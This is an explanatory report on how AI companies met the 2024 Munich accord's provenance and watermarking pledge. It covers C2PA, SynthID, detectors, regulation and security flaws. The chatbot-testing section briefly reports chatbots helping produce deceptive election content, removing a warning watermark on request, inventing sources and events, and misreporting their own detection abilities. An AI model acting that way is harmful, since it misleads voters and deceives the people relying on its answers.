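# What companies delivered on the Munich accord's pledge to build provenance and watermarking tools

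## What the accord promised and how companies reported on it

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement against AI-made election fakes. Twenty technology companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference. More than 40 countries with over four billion people were to hold elections that year, and deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video of events that never happened) had begun to appear in campaigns. One robocall used a fake Joe Biden voice to urge voters to stay home from the New Hampshire primary. The first of the companies' eight commitments was to develop and implement technology against such fakes, chiefly tools that identify AI-generated media or certify authentic media. Whether they kept that commitment depends on how one interprets the accord's loose wording and how far one trusts the companies' own accounts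 of their work.

MeriTalk listed the original signatories as the social media companies LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X, along with Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Arm, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, McAfee, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, Stability AI, Trend Micro and Truepic. Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr joined later, bringing the total to 27 on the convener's page, Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Arm designs processors, Snap runs a messaging app and McAfee sells security software, so the Munich Security Conference (2024) announced that each commitment applied only where it was relevant to a company's services.

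The accord is not enforceable. *Big Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election disinformation* (Associated Press, published by Euronews, 2024) describes it as a voluntary pact to adopt "reasonable precautions". The signatories did not name an auditor or agree on how to measure progress. They limited their promises to steps "through 2024", so the accord does not cover later elections.

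### The wording of the first commitment

The signed text, AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers only convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. Its first commitment has three clauses.

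Under clause 1a, signatories would support the development of technology that identifies realistic AI-generated images, certifies the authenticity and origin of content, or does both. The clause gives classifiers, watermarking and signed metadata as examples, and it names C2PA, an open standard for signed information about a file's origin, and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. A company could meet this commitment simply by joining a standards body. Clause 1b is even looser. Signatories would continue investing in new provenance technology for audio, video and images, but the clause specifies no amount or product, so a company that was already investing only had to continue.

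Clause 1c comes closest to a commitment that could be checked. Signatories would be "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate," to realistic audio, video and images that users generate with their models. But this wording gives companies latitude. "Working toward" covers a company that had attached nothing by December 2024 but had a project under way. "As appropriate" lets the company choose the cases. "Machine-readable" means only that software can read the information, so a hidden tag satisfies the clause even if no person ever sees it. This latitude matters because labels may put customers off. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Watermarking*, a study of US and EU policy documents, that without outside pressure developers may put their financial priorities ahead of such transparency.

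The accord also excludes text. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, criticised this early on because chatbots had already helped bad actors spread election misinformation. Research models, demos and models meant primarily for business customers are excluded too, so an image generator sold mainly to advertising agencies would be exempt even if millions of voters saw its pictures. The accord does cover openly released models, but the Center found the pledge unconvincing from Meta and Stability AI, which were giving away unsecured models that anyone could adapt.

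Two other commitments cover what happens on platforms. Under the third, signatories would seek to detect deceptive election content on their services, for instance by reading the identifiers that AI companies attach. Under the fourth, they would seek to "appropriately address" what they detected, which might include telling users that a picture is AI-generated. On a strict reading, then, a company kept the first commitment if it built tools and attached marks. If the commitment is judged by its purpose, voters also had to be able to see the result.

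The strict reading fits the text better, because the signatories put detection and labelling in separate commitments. A company that only makes images also has no control over what a social network does with them. But the first commitment opens with implementing technology "to mitigate risks", and a mark that nobody reads mitigates very little. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, took the broader reading at the launch. He understood the companies to be willing to use provenance and watermarking so that electorates would recognise a deepfake.

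### One image, from generator to feed

Suppose a user asks a consumer image generator for a realistic photograph of election workers tipping ballots into a skip. If the generator's maker uses an invisible watermark, software then shifts many of the generated image's pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can find.

Signed metadata follows the C2PA standard. The generator writes a manifest, a record stored in the file that shows, for example, that an AI model created the image and which software was used. The manifest includes a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. The company signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is valid, which shows that the record came from the key's holder, and that a newly computed hash matches the signed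 one, which shows that the picture has not changed since the company signed it. Cameras and news organisations can sign real photographs the same way, so the standard also serves the other half of clause 1a, certifying authentic content. This data, known publicly as Content Credentials, can give viewers a good deal of detail, including a history of edits. A valid signature confirms the record's source, but not whether the scene or its caption is true.

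When the user posts the picture, many platforms resize and re-encode it, which may discard the manifest. A screenshot creates a new file without one. This loss, known as stripping, takes no skill and often involves no bad intent. Because of stripping, and because most genuine photographs carry no manifest, a missing manifest does not show whether a picture is genuine.

The watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels. A detector measures how strongly the pattern is present and compares the result with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more damaged marks but also causes more false alarms. A viewer usually learns from a hit only that a particular company's generator made all or part of the image. A miss does not show whether another company's generator made the image, and heavy editing can destroy the mark. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both kinds of signal,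 but the company acknowledges on its help page that a determined bad actor can remove them (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

If both marks are gone, only a classifier is left. Developers train this kind of model on real and AI-made pictures until it can score how likely a new one is to be synthetic. Its great advantage is that it needs no cooperation from whoever made the image. But the score is a guess, and on a social network even a fairly accurate classifier can wrongly flag many real pictures. If, for illustration, 1% of a million uploads are AI-made, a classifier that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real pictures will flag 9,500 fakes and 49,500 genuine images. About five in six of the flagged images are therefore real. Classifiers also tend to do worse on generators that were not in their training data. Adobe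 told Warner in 2024 that it did not think detection tools were accurate enough yet and would concentrate on provenance instead.

Fábrega and colleagues conclude that no such method fully solves the problem, and the signatories wrote much the same into the accord. These methods help a voter only if the maker marks the image, the mark survives the upload, and the platform checks for the mark and displays a visible label. On a strict reading, the first commitment covers only the first of these steps.

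### Letters, updates and a review

Warner was the first to ask for details. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), he wrote to all 26 signatories other than Zefr on 14 May 2024, asking nine questions and giving them ten days to answer. In the first question, which went well beyond clause 1c, he asked how each company attached content credentials to media made with its products, whether its licence terms required the same of firms that built on those products, and whether it labelled AI content that it distributed for others.

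In August 2024, Senator Mark Warner published 20 replies from companies. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota had not replied, while Microsoft also answered for its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024), he complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how companies enforced their policies, too few channels for victims of impersonation, and weak information-sharing between firms. He saw promise in work on standards, and his main complaints were not about provenance or watermarking.

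The companies followed with their own update in September 2024, the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, which carries statements from 13 signatories. Each company chose what to write about. Some statements are concrete, such as OpenAI's, which said it was adding C2PA metadata to all images from DALL·E 3, then its latest image model. OpenAI also reported on marks for two research previews that were arguably outside the accord. Google, by contrast, was "actively exploring" ways to bring Content Credentials into its products. LG AI Research offered as its contribution an office chatbot that cites its sources, which is outside the accord's scope both because it produces text and because it is for business use.

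To assess all 27 signatories, the Brennan Center asked them for evidence in December 2024, and 12 replied. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) combined those replies with the letters to Warner and the September statements. It found that 85% of companies had given Warner some information, and that across the three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded every time. Even these responses could contain little information. In the emails released by the Brennan Center (2025), Google's reply about the accord only referred back to its September update.

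The rating method is in an appendix, Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The reviewers assumed good faith, accepted every claim as true and compared it with the actions that the accord lists. They rated each commitment as met, partially met or not met, with "not applicable" for companies whose products gave them nothing to do. Silence counted as "not met", and 65.5% of all such ratings came from companies that had sent no report at all. The combined score was the best of a company's three results. The company tables from the Brennan Center (2025) give these combined ratings for the first commitment:

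| Rating | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 11 | Adobe, Amazon, Arm, ElevenLabs, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, Truepic |
| Partially met | 8 | Anthropic, IBM, Inflection, LG AI Research, Nota, Snap, Stability AI, TrueMedia |
| Not met | 5 | GitHub, Intuit, NetApp, X, Zefr |
| Not applicable | 3 | Gen, McAfee, Trend Micro |

The companies in the top row earned their ratings for quite different things. Arm's rating rests largely on its C2PA membership and security work on its chips, which support technology in the sense of clause 1a but do not mark any images. LinkedIn earned the same rating for labelling content that arrived with C2PA metadata, which on a strict reading belongs under the third and fourth commitments. Anthropic's "partially met" is odd for a different reason, since the company offers no models that generate images, audio or video and so had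 nothing to mark under clause 1c. X scored "not met" because it did not address the subject in its letter to Warner.

The table is therefore a fair guide to which companies could name something specific they had done. It does not show whether the tools worked, and the Center did not claim that it did. For any future accord, the Center recommended, among other things, stricter rules on reporting and verification, and independent audits paid for from a common fund of the signatories. The Center later tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again that October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of them could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

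### The request for new promises in 2026

On 16 March 2026, with the accord lapsed and another US election coming, Warner wrote to 17 companies, nine of them signatories if one counts TikTok's US business. The other eight included xAI, Midjourney and Canva, which make or edit images. The letter, reproduced in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), drops most of the accord's 2024 qualifiers. Warner urged AI companies to attach robust credentials, including metadata and prominent visible watermarks, to "any media created using your products", and to bind resellers to do the same. He asked platforms to screen uploads for those signals and use classifiers on files that lacked them. These tasks are close to what the purposive reading of the accord would require, but the letter was still only a request,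 and Warner himself called voluntary efforts no substitute for federal legislation.

The response was patchy. In June, Bernard compared companies' public election plans and mentioned no direct reply to the senator. OpenAI said it used both SynthID and C2PA metadata, and Meta said it identified AI content through C2PA. Microsoft appeared to have published nothing new for the midterms, and xAI had no clear election policy.

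In October, senior Democrats warned technology firms of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). A day later Warner, who was up for re-election, told reporters that he had sent 25 companies a "fairly testy letter" about their promise to take down or clearly label AI election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). If he meant the Munich accord, he was holding the companies to more than they had agreed to. They had not promised in it to remove fakes, and their commitment to "appropriately address" them had expired at the end of 2024.

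## How OpenAI and Google marked AI output and let people check it

OpenAI and Google both attached marks to AI-made media in 2024, which is most of what they had pledged in clause 1c. Checking those marks was harder. Anyone could read OpenAI's metadata on C2PA's website, but only if the file still contained it. Google didn't let the general public check for its invisible watermark until November 2025, and OpenAI opened its own checker in May 2026, more than sixteen months after the accord's term ended.

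### OpenAI's metadata and its classifier

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images from DALL·E 3 in early February 2024. According to McKay, in *OpenAI Says DALL·E 3 to Adopt C2PA Standard for Image Metadata*, this happened the same day Meta made a similar announcement, about ten days before the companies signed in Munich. OpenAI's main contribution under clause 1c therefore predated the accord.

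On 7 May 2024, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) announced that the company was joining C2PA's steering committee. OpenAI had also put an inaudible watermark into speech from Voice Engine, a custom-voice model then in limited preview. It invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to a classifier that estimates whether an image came from DALL·E 3. By August, the metadata also recorded edits that users made to their images in ChatGPT.

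In a case study that Partnership on AI (2024) published that March, OpenAI had explained why it was interested in a classifier. Metadata helps a viewer only if the browser or platform reads it, and few did. OpenAI also considered watermarks fairly easy for a motivated person to evade. A classifier might still work on a screenshot.

In OpenAI's internal tests, an early version of its image detector correctly identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. Compression, cropping and saturation changes had little effect on its accuracy, but other edits reduced it. The detector also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' generators.

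How many flags are right again depends on how common such images are. If a share *p* of the images comes from DALL·E 3 and the rest are not AI-generated, the chance that a flagged image really came from DALL·E 3 is

0.98*p* / (0.98*p* + 0.005(1 − *p*)).

Suppose someone runs 100,000 images through the classifier and 100 of them are from DALL·E 3. The classifier catches 98 of those, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% it also flags about 500 of the others, so only about one flag in six is right. If one image in ten is from DALL·E 3, as might happen at a fact-checking desk that receives mostly suspicious pictures, about 96% of the flags are right. The classifier could therefore be useful to the journalists who tested it but unsuitable for screening a social network.

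The classifier missed at least 90% of images from other companies' generators, so it could not serve as a general detector of AI-made pictures. A flag on one of these images would correctly suggest that it was AI-made but point to the wrong company.

### Sora's marks

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was a small research preview for much of 2024. The company promised C2PA metadata only for the broad launch, so the preview lacked it, though the preview was arguably outside the accord.

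OpenAI later added both metadata and a visible watermark. On Sora 2, released in autumn 2025, the watermark is a small logo that moves around the frame. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested the model on 20 false claims. According to its *OpenAI's Sora* (2025), the model produced videos for 16 of them, and the videos initially carried the watermark. But The Decoder reported that free online tools could remove it within minutes, leaving only a slight blur.

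### How SynthID works

Google DeepMind announced SynthID in August 2023, so it too predates the accord. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version. One neural network, the encoder, adds a faint pattern to a finished image, and a second, the decoder, looks for that pattern. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use the same watermark and detector for all its image models.

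Google trains the networks to make as few detection errors as possible while keeping the mark invisible. In simplified form, training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise the average of

ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here *x* is the original image, *f*(*x*) is the marked one, τ is a random everyday change such as compression or cropping, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition on the right limits the visible difference *d* between the two images to a small amount, ε. A larger ε would allow a sturdier mark, but people might start to notice it.

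After training, engineers set the decoder's threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate. In a published comparison with other watermarks, Gowal and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% for SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners. At that rate, scanning a million unmarked images would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so watermark detection still has the base-rate problem.

SynthID can also carry a payload, a short hidden message that can, for example, distinguish one generator from another. Longer messages are harder to hide and recover. To test whether the mark is visible, team members try to pick out the marked copy when shown it beside an unmarked one. The team aims for a success rate close to chance. Logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white pictures are especially hard to mark because they have few places to hide a pattern.

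Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Restricting access to the detector serves that aim, since anyone who can query it freely can find out whether a tampered image still triggers it, but it also makes the detector of little use to voters.

SynthID also marks the frames of a video and adds an inaudible signal to audio. For text, it slightly biases a language model's choices among plausible next words, and a detector looks for the resulting statistical pattern.

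### Google's products and its first detectors

By September 2024, Google's SynthID watermark covered text, audio, images and video. Detection was less widely available. Developers could check images through a Google Cloud tool, but Google didn't launch its first dedicated portal, SynthID Detector, until 20 May 2025. The portal opened to early testers, with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). It also worked mainly on the output of Google's own services (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025, *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*).

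By then, Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content, including output from its Gemini, Imagen, Lyria and Veo models. It had also released its text watermark as open-source software so that other developers could build it into their models. The release was a contribution to the field, but the accord did not cover text.

From 20 November 2025, anyone could upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). That week Google also began adding C2PA metadata to images from its Nano Banana Pro model in Gemini, Google Ads and its cloud service Vertex AI. It used the same standard for photographs taken with the Pixel 10, the first smartphone with Content Credentials in its built-in camera app.

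### Fifty image generators in 2025

OpenAI and Google were ahead of most of the market. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from an open request for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the providers' documentation and any available code, inspected the images' metadata and ran the watermark detectors they could find.

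Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38%, used some machine-readable mark. The abstract's description of these practices as "adequate" is generous, because five of the 19 marked only some of their images and six systems relied on easily stripped metadata alone. Eight out of ten companies that ran their own models used a mark, a much higher share than among the rest. ChatGPT attached C2PA metadata, while Gemini used an invisible watermark and ordinary metadata.

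The study puts the share of systems that visibly label deepfakes at 18% (nine systems) in its results section but at 8% in its abstract. The lower figure fits a count of only the four systems whose users could not remove the label. The other five let users turn it off or pay to remove it. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini was among the nine.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that marks often disappeared when another business built on a model. Of ten systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, only two showed any mark, even though several of the models' developers used watermarks on their own services. A voluntary pledge by the largest companies could not solve this problem unless they also required their customers to follow it.

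### Public checks in 2026

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark two years after telling Partnership on AI that watermarks were easy to evade. On 19 May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface would carry SynthID as well as C2PA metadata.

OpenAI also previewed a public web page that checks an uploaded image for both marks. If the page finds neither, it gives no verdict, because someone may have removed them. OpenAI added marks and checks for supported audio on 31 July. The tool still could not check video in September, when EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed it. A user who suspected that a clip came from Sora could at best upload a still from it.

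On the same day in May, Google announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that it was adding the SynthID check to Search immediately and to Chrome within weeks. The Gemini app, which by then also checked audio and video for SynthID, began reading Content Credentials. People had already used the Gemini check 50 million times, and Google had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos.

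Google has since begun opening SynthID Detector to everyone. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, it recognises media from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. A shared detector is more useful than a separate one for each company because someone who finds a suspicious picture rarely knows which generator made it.

The watermark can still fail. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, noted that websites claiming to remove SynthID marks already existed in May.

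OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) presented SynthID and the checker as protection against misleading deepfakes. The company also acknowledged that most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging apps. Because the checker is a separate web page, it helps only people who are already suspicious enough to upload the file. OpenAI said it would be happy to work with social media companies that wanted to use the marks when deciding which civic content to recommend.

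### The California and EU rules

California turned much of clause 1c into law while the accord was still running. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) on 19 September 2024. On 13 October 2025, he signed a second law that postponed the act's start to 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025).

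The act applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. TechInformed sets out the main duties:

- Providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio. Where technically feasible and reasonable, it must identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.
- They must offer users the option of a visible disclosure.
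- They must provide a detection tool that accepts a file or a web address and checks for content from their own system.
- They must require companies that license their systems to keep the hidden disclosure working.

This is far stricter than "working toward" marks "as appropriate", and the licensing rule addresses the gap that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. The penalty of $5,000 per violation per day is modest for these companies. A violation lasting 30 days would cost $150,000. Duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027, and those for makers of cameras and other capture devices begin on 1 January 2028. In August 2026, lawmakers were already considering a rewrite that would remove the user threshold and the optional visible disclosure.

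The European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output, including text, in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Under Article 50(4), those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

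These transparency rules also began to apply on 2 August 2026, but according to Indicator, all providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable. The 82 signatories of the relevant part of a voluntary EU code of practice went further and agreed to build a detector. Google announced on 24 July that it was signing the code (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). On 5 October OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU, expressly to comply with the EU AI Act.

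OpenAI and Google launched their wider public checks about eleven weeks before the August deadline. Neither company cited the new laws in its May announcement, but the timing suggests that legal duties had at least some influence.

Other companies were slower. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS surveyed 13 companies that met California's traffic threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The researchers ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector identified every image from that company's own generator. This standard is demanding because a single miss fails it, but recognising their own company's output was the easiest version of the task for these tools.

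### What chatbots told people who asked

Many people will ask a chatbot whether a picture or video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested for NewsGuard how well three chatbots answer, using 20 Sora videos based on false claims. They gave each chatbot every video with and without its visible watermark, and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Each chatbot therefore gave 40 answers for the watermarked videos and 40 for the unwatermarked ones. They counted refusals as failures.

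| Chatbot | Failed without visible watermark | Failed with visible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The visible mark clearly helped, though Grok attributed one marked clip to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests. Gemini did much better on Google's own output. In a small extra test, it recognised all five Nano Banana Pro images after NewsGuard had removed their visible marks. Twenty videos are too few to measure failure rates precisely, but the gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance.

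The Brennan Center ran a similar test on election fakes in its 2026 study. The researchers asked major chatbots to write 100 prompts for deceptive election content. Most refused, but Grok complied, and every media tool the researchers then tried produced at least some convincing fakes. When they showed the results to chatbots, some chatbots invented events behind the images or credited them to real photographers, co-author Lawrence Norden said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

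Ahmed reports that the Center repeated the test after California's law took effect, and the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. This alone does not show that a company broke the law, which requires a detection tool but does not require that tool to be the chatbot. Norden saw a different weakness in the law, which does not require one company's tool to read another's marks.

Visible marks proved unreliable too. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT offered to make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark and refused to remove it, but a faster version removed it on request. Gemini put a visible watermark on its images in the spring but had stopped by October. ChatGPT now answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI confirmed that it had adopted this policy to make people less likely to mistake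 an imagined scene for evidence.

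## Open tools, signed campaign media and deepfake detectors from Adobe, Microsoft and smaller signatories

Adobe, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes image-authentication software, put much of their effort into the other half of clause 1a, certifying authentic media. Their tools let photographers, newsrooms and campaigns sign their own pictures and videos. The tools use a standard that predates the accord, and in April 2026 researchers reported that the standard did not meet its security goals.

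### Adobe's software before and after February 2024

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, and four of the six later signed the accord. According to C2PA's news page, the coalition released its first specification in January 2022 and the official Content Credentials icon in October 2023. Also in October 2023, Leica shipped the first consumer camera that could sign photographs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

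By September 2024, Adobe was offering free, open-source software for recording how a file was made and whether AI was involved. Adobe attached credentials to images from Firefly, its family of generative models. Photoshop and Lightroom users could choose whether to add them to their own work.

In its statement to the AI Elections Accord, Adobe gave no start dates for these features but listed some developments since the signing. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe co-founded to promote the standard, had grown to more than 3,300 members. Adobe had also released an open-source video player that displays credentials and helped the US party conventions add verifiable attribution to official campaign material created there. It did not say how much material carried the attribution or whether any voters checked it. These steps satisfied clause 1b, but much of the work would probably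 have happened without the accord.

Adobe's main launch in 2025 was Content Authenticity for Enterprise. It brought credentials to marketing products such as GenStudio, according to Adobe's *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises*.

### Recovering stripped credentials

On the day of the accord, Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024) suggested backing up provenance metadata with an invisible watermark and exploring fingerprints, which are codes computed from a picture's content. Software can use either one to find the original metadata in a database if the copy attached to the file is lost. In guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and Australian authorities called the combination of metadata, watermark and fingerprint "Durable Content Credentials".

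Adobe's open-source watermark for this purpose is TrustMark. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found that the standard detector for every TrustMark variant reported a mark in 5.9–15.3% of unmarked images. Each false alarm could link a picture to the provenance record of someone else's image.

The researchers recommend checking for a particular key instead. If the key has *n* bits, the verifier accepts a match only when at least *k* of them agree, with *k* chosen so that

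Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ ≤ 10⁻⁶, summing from *i* = *k* to *n*.

The left side is the chance that random bits would match the key that well. For a 32-bit key, at least 30 bits must agree. This check works for someone testing whether a video came from a particular campaign, but a person with an unfamiliar picture does not know which key to expect. Even when Kazempourradi and colleagues combined watermarks and fingerprints, they matched only 69% of the altered image copies in their joint test.

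### Microsoft's pilot for campaigns

In February 2024, Microsoft promised to launch a Content Credentials service for political candidates in March. By September, it had a pilot in which campaigns and news organisations could sign their own media. Truepic supplied the camera software for an app that attached credentials when participants took a picture or video. Microsoft also added credentials to AI images from Bing Image Creator, a step that falls under clause 1c.

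Neither company said in its September statement how many campaigns were in the pilot. Microsoft reported holding more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants, but these figures don't measure how many campaigns signed their videos. It is unclear whether the pilot is still running, since Microsoft appears to have published no new plans for the 2026 midterms.

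Truepic said it equipped the Carter Center, a US nonprofit that observes elections, to capture photos and videos with Content Credentials during Venezuela's 2024 election. The Center had never used provenance technology before. The technology suits election monitors because a government that disputes their findings may also dispute their pictures.

### What a signed campaign video proves

A person spreading a fake has good reason to remove its mark, but a campaign that signs a genuine video wants viewers to find the signature. The campaign can also point to the signed original if an opponent calls the video a deepfake.

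The standard sets three levels for a manifest. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA defines them roughly as follows:

- A *well-formed* manifest follows the format rules.
- A *valid* manifest is also unchanged since signing, with a signature that passes the cryptographic and date checks.
- A *trusted* manifest also has a signing certificate that the checking software can trace to an issuer on its list of trusted authorities.

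A matching hash shows that the protected part of the file has not changed since signing, but it does not show that a candidate's statements in the video are true.

A valid signature may not by itself identify the campaign either, because since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has based trust on the identity of the software or device that signs the file, not the person using it. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) is a separate specification that lets a named person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and record their role in making a file. The group approved version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, eight weeks before the US presidential election.

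Signing at the moment of capture gives stronger evidence about a photograph. *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (Ibrahim, 2026) argues that it verifies the picture's origin and critical metadata and shows whether anyone has altered it. Ibrahim is a Truepic executive with an interest in the technology, but he too says it is "not a silver bullet".

An unsigned video, by contrast, proves almost nothing. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, from the news industry's technical standards body, found a C2PA manifest in only 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%, by July 2026. If *r* is the share of genuine images with a signature and no fakes have one, a missing signature multiplies the odds that an image is fake by

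1 / (1 − *r*).

If 0.22% of genuine images carry signatures, the factor is a negligible 1.002 or so. If 90% did, it would be 10. Goedecke, a software blogger, therefore argues that C2PA needs nearly universal use to work. That may never happen, and some people have good reasons not to sign. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that not all creators want to be identified.

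### The security analysis of April 2026

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe their paper, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators (programs that check manifests) and an early version of the coalition's certification scheme. They also used formal methods, modelling the protocol mathematically to work out what an attacker could do. Most of the team worked at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member worked at the NSA. Krawetz, who runs a photo forensics service, had been evaluating C2PA since 2021.

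The team tested C2PA against two goals that the coalition claims and three that the researchers consider essential. They found all five unmet:

| Goal | Set by | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering with the credentials | C2PA | Validators can accept signatures from compromised keys |
| Detect changes to the protected part of the file | C2PA | Validators can accept signatures from compromised keys |
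| Agree on the signing time | Researchers | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Give the same verdict in every conforming validator | Researchers | Validators contradict each other |
| Detect changes anywhere in the file | Researchers | An attacker can alter data outside the protected part |

Stolen or misused signing keys are the most serious problem because they undermine all five goals. The issuer can revoke the certificate that goes with such a key, but C2PA made checking for revocation optional, partly to protect privacy, since the only method it permits involves an online query about the certificate. Under version 2.3, a manifest fails for this reason only if a check finds that the certificate has been revoked, so a validator that never checks can still report the signature as valid.

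In an example from Golaszewski and colleagues, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed users that the certificate had been revoked. A forger with a signing key like this camera's could present an AI-made picture of ballot tampering as a camera original.

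An attacker can also replace a file's timestamp without breaking the signature, because the timestamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. This could matter in a dispute over whether a candidate made a remark before or after some event. Location data can be unreliable too. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves it outside the protected part of the file so that users can remove it later. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning.

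Genuine files can also stop validating. An image from a pilot run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

The researchers accept that C2PA's underlying cryptography is sound, and someone without a usable key still cannot change a signed video's protected pixels without invalidating the signature. The coalition could object that it never promised three of the five goals. But a newsroom checking a leaked campaign video needs to know when someone signed it and needs two approved tools to produce the same result. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until it improves.

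### The coalition's response

*C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) responded to many earlier criticisms in September 2025, before the study came out. It defended C2PA's use of a certificate system with a 30-year history and stressed that credentials do not show whether a claim is true. The study's main objection is to how C2PA combined established parts, which neither point addresses.

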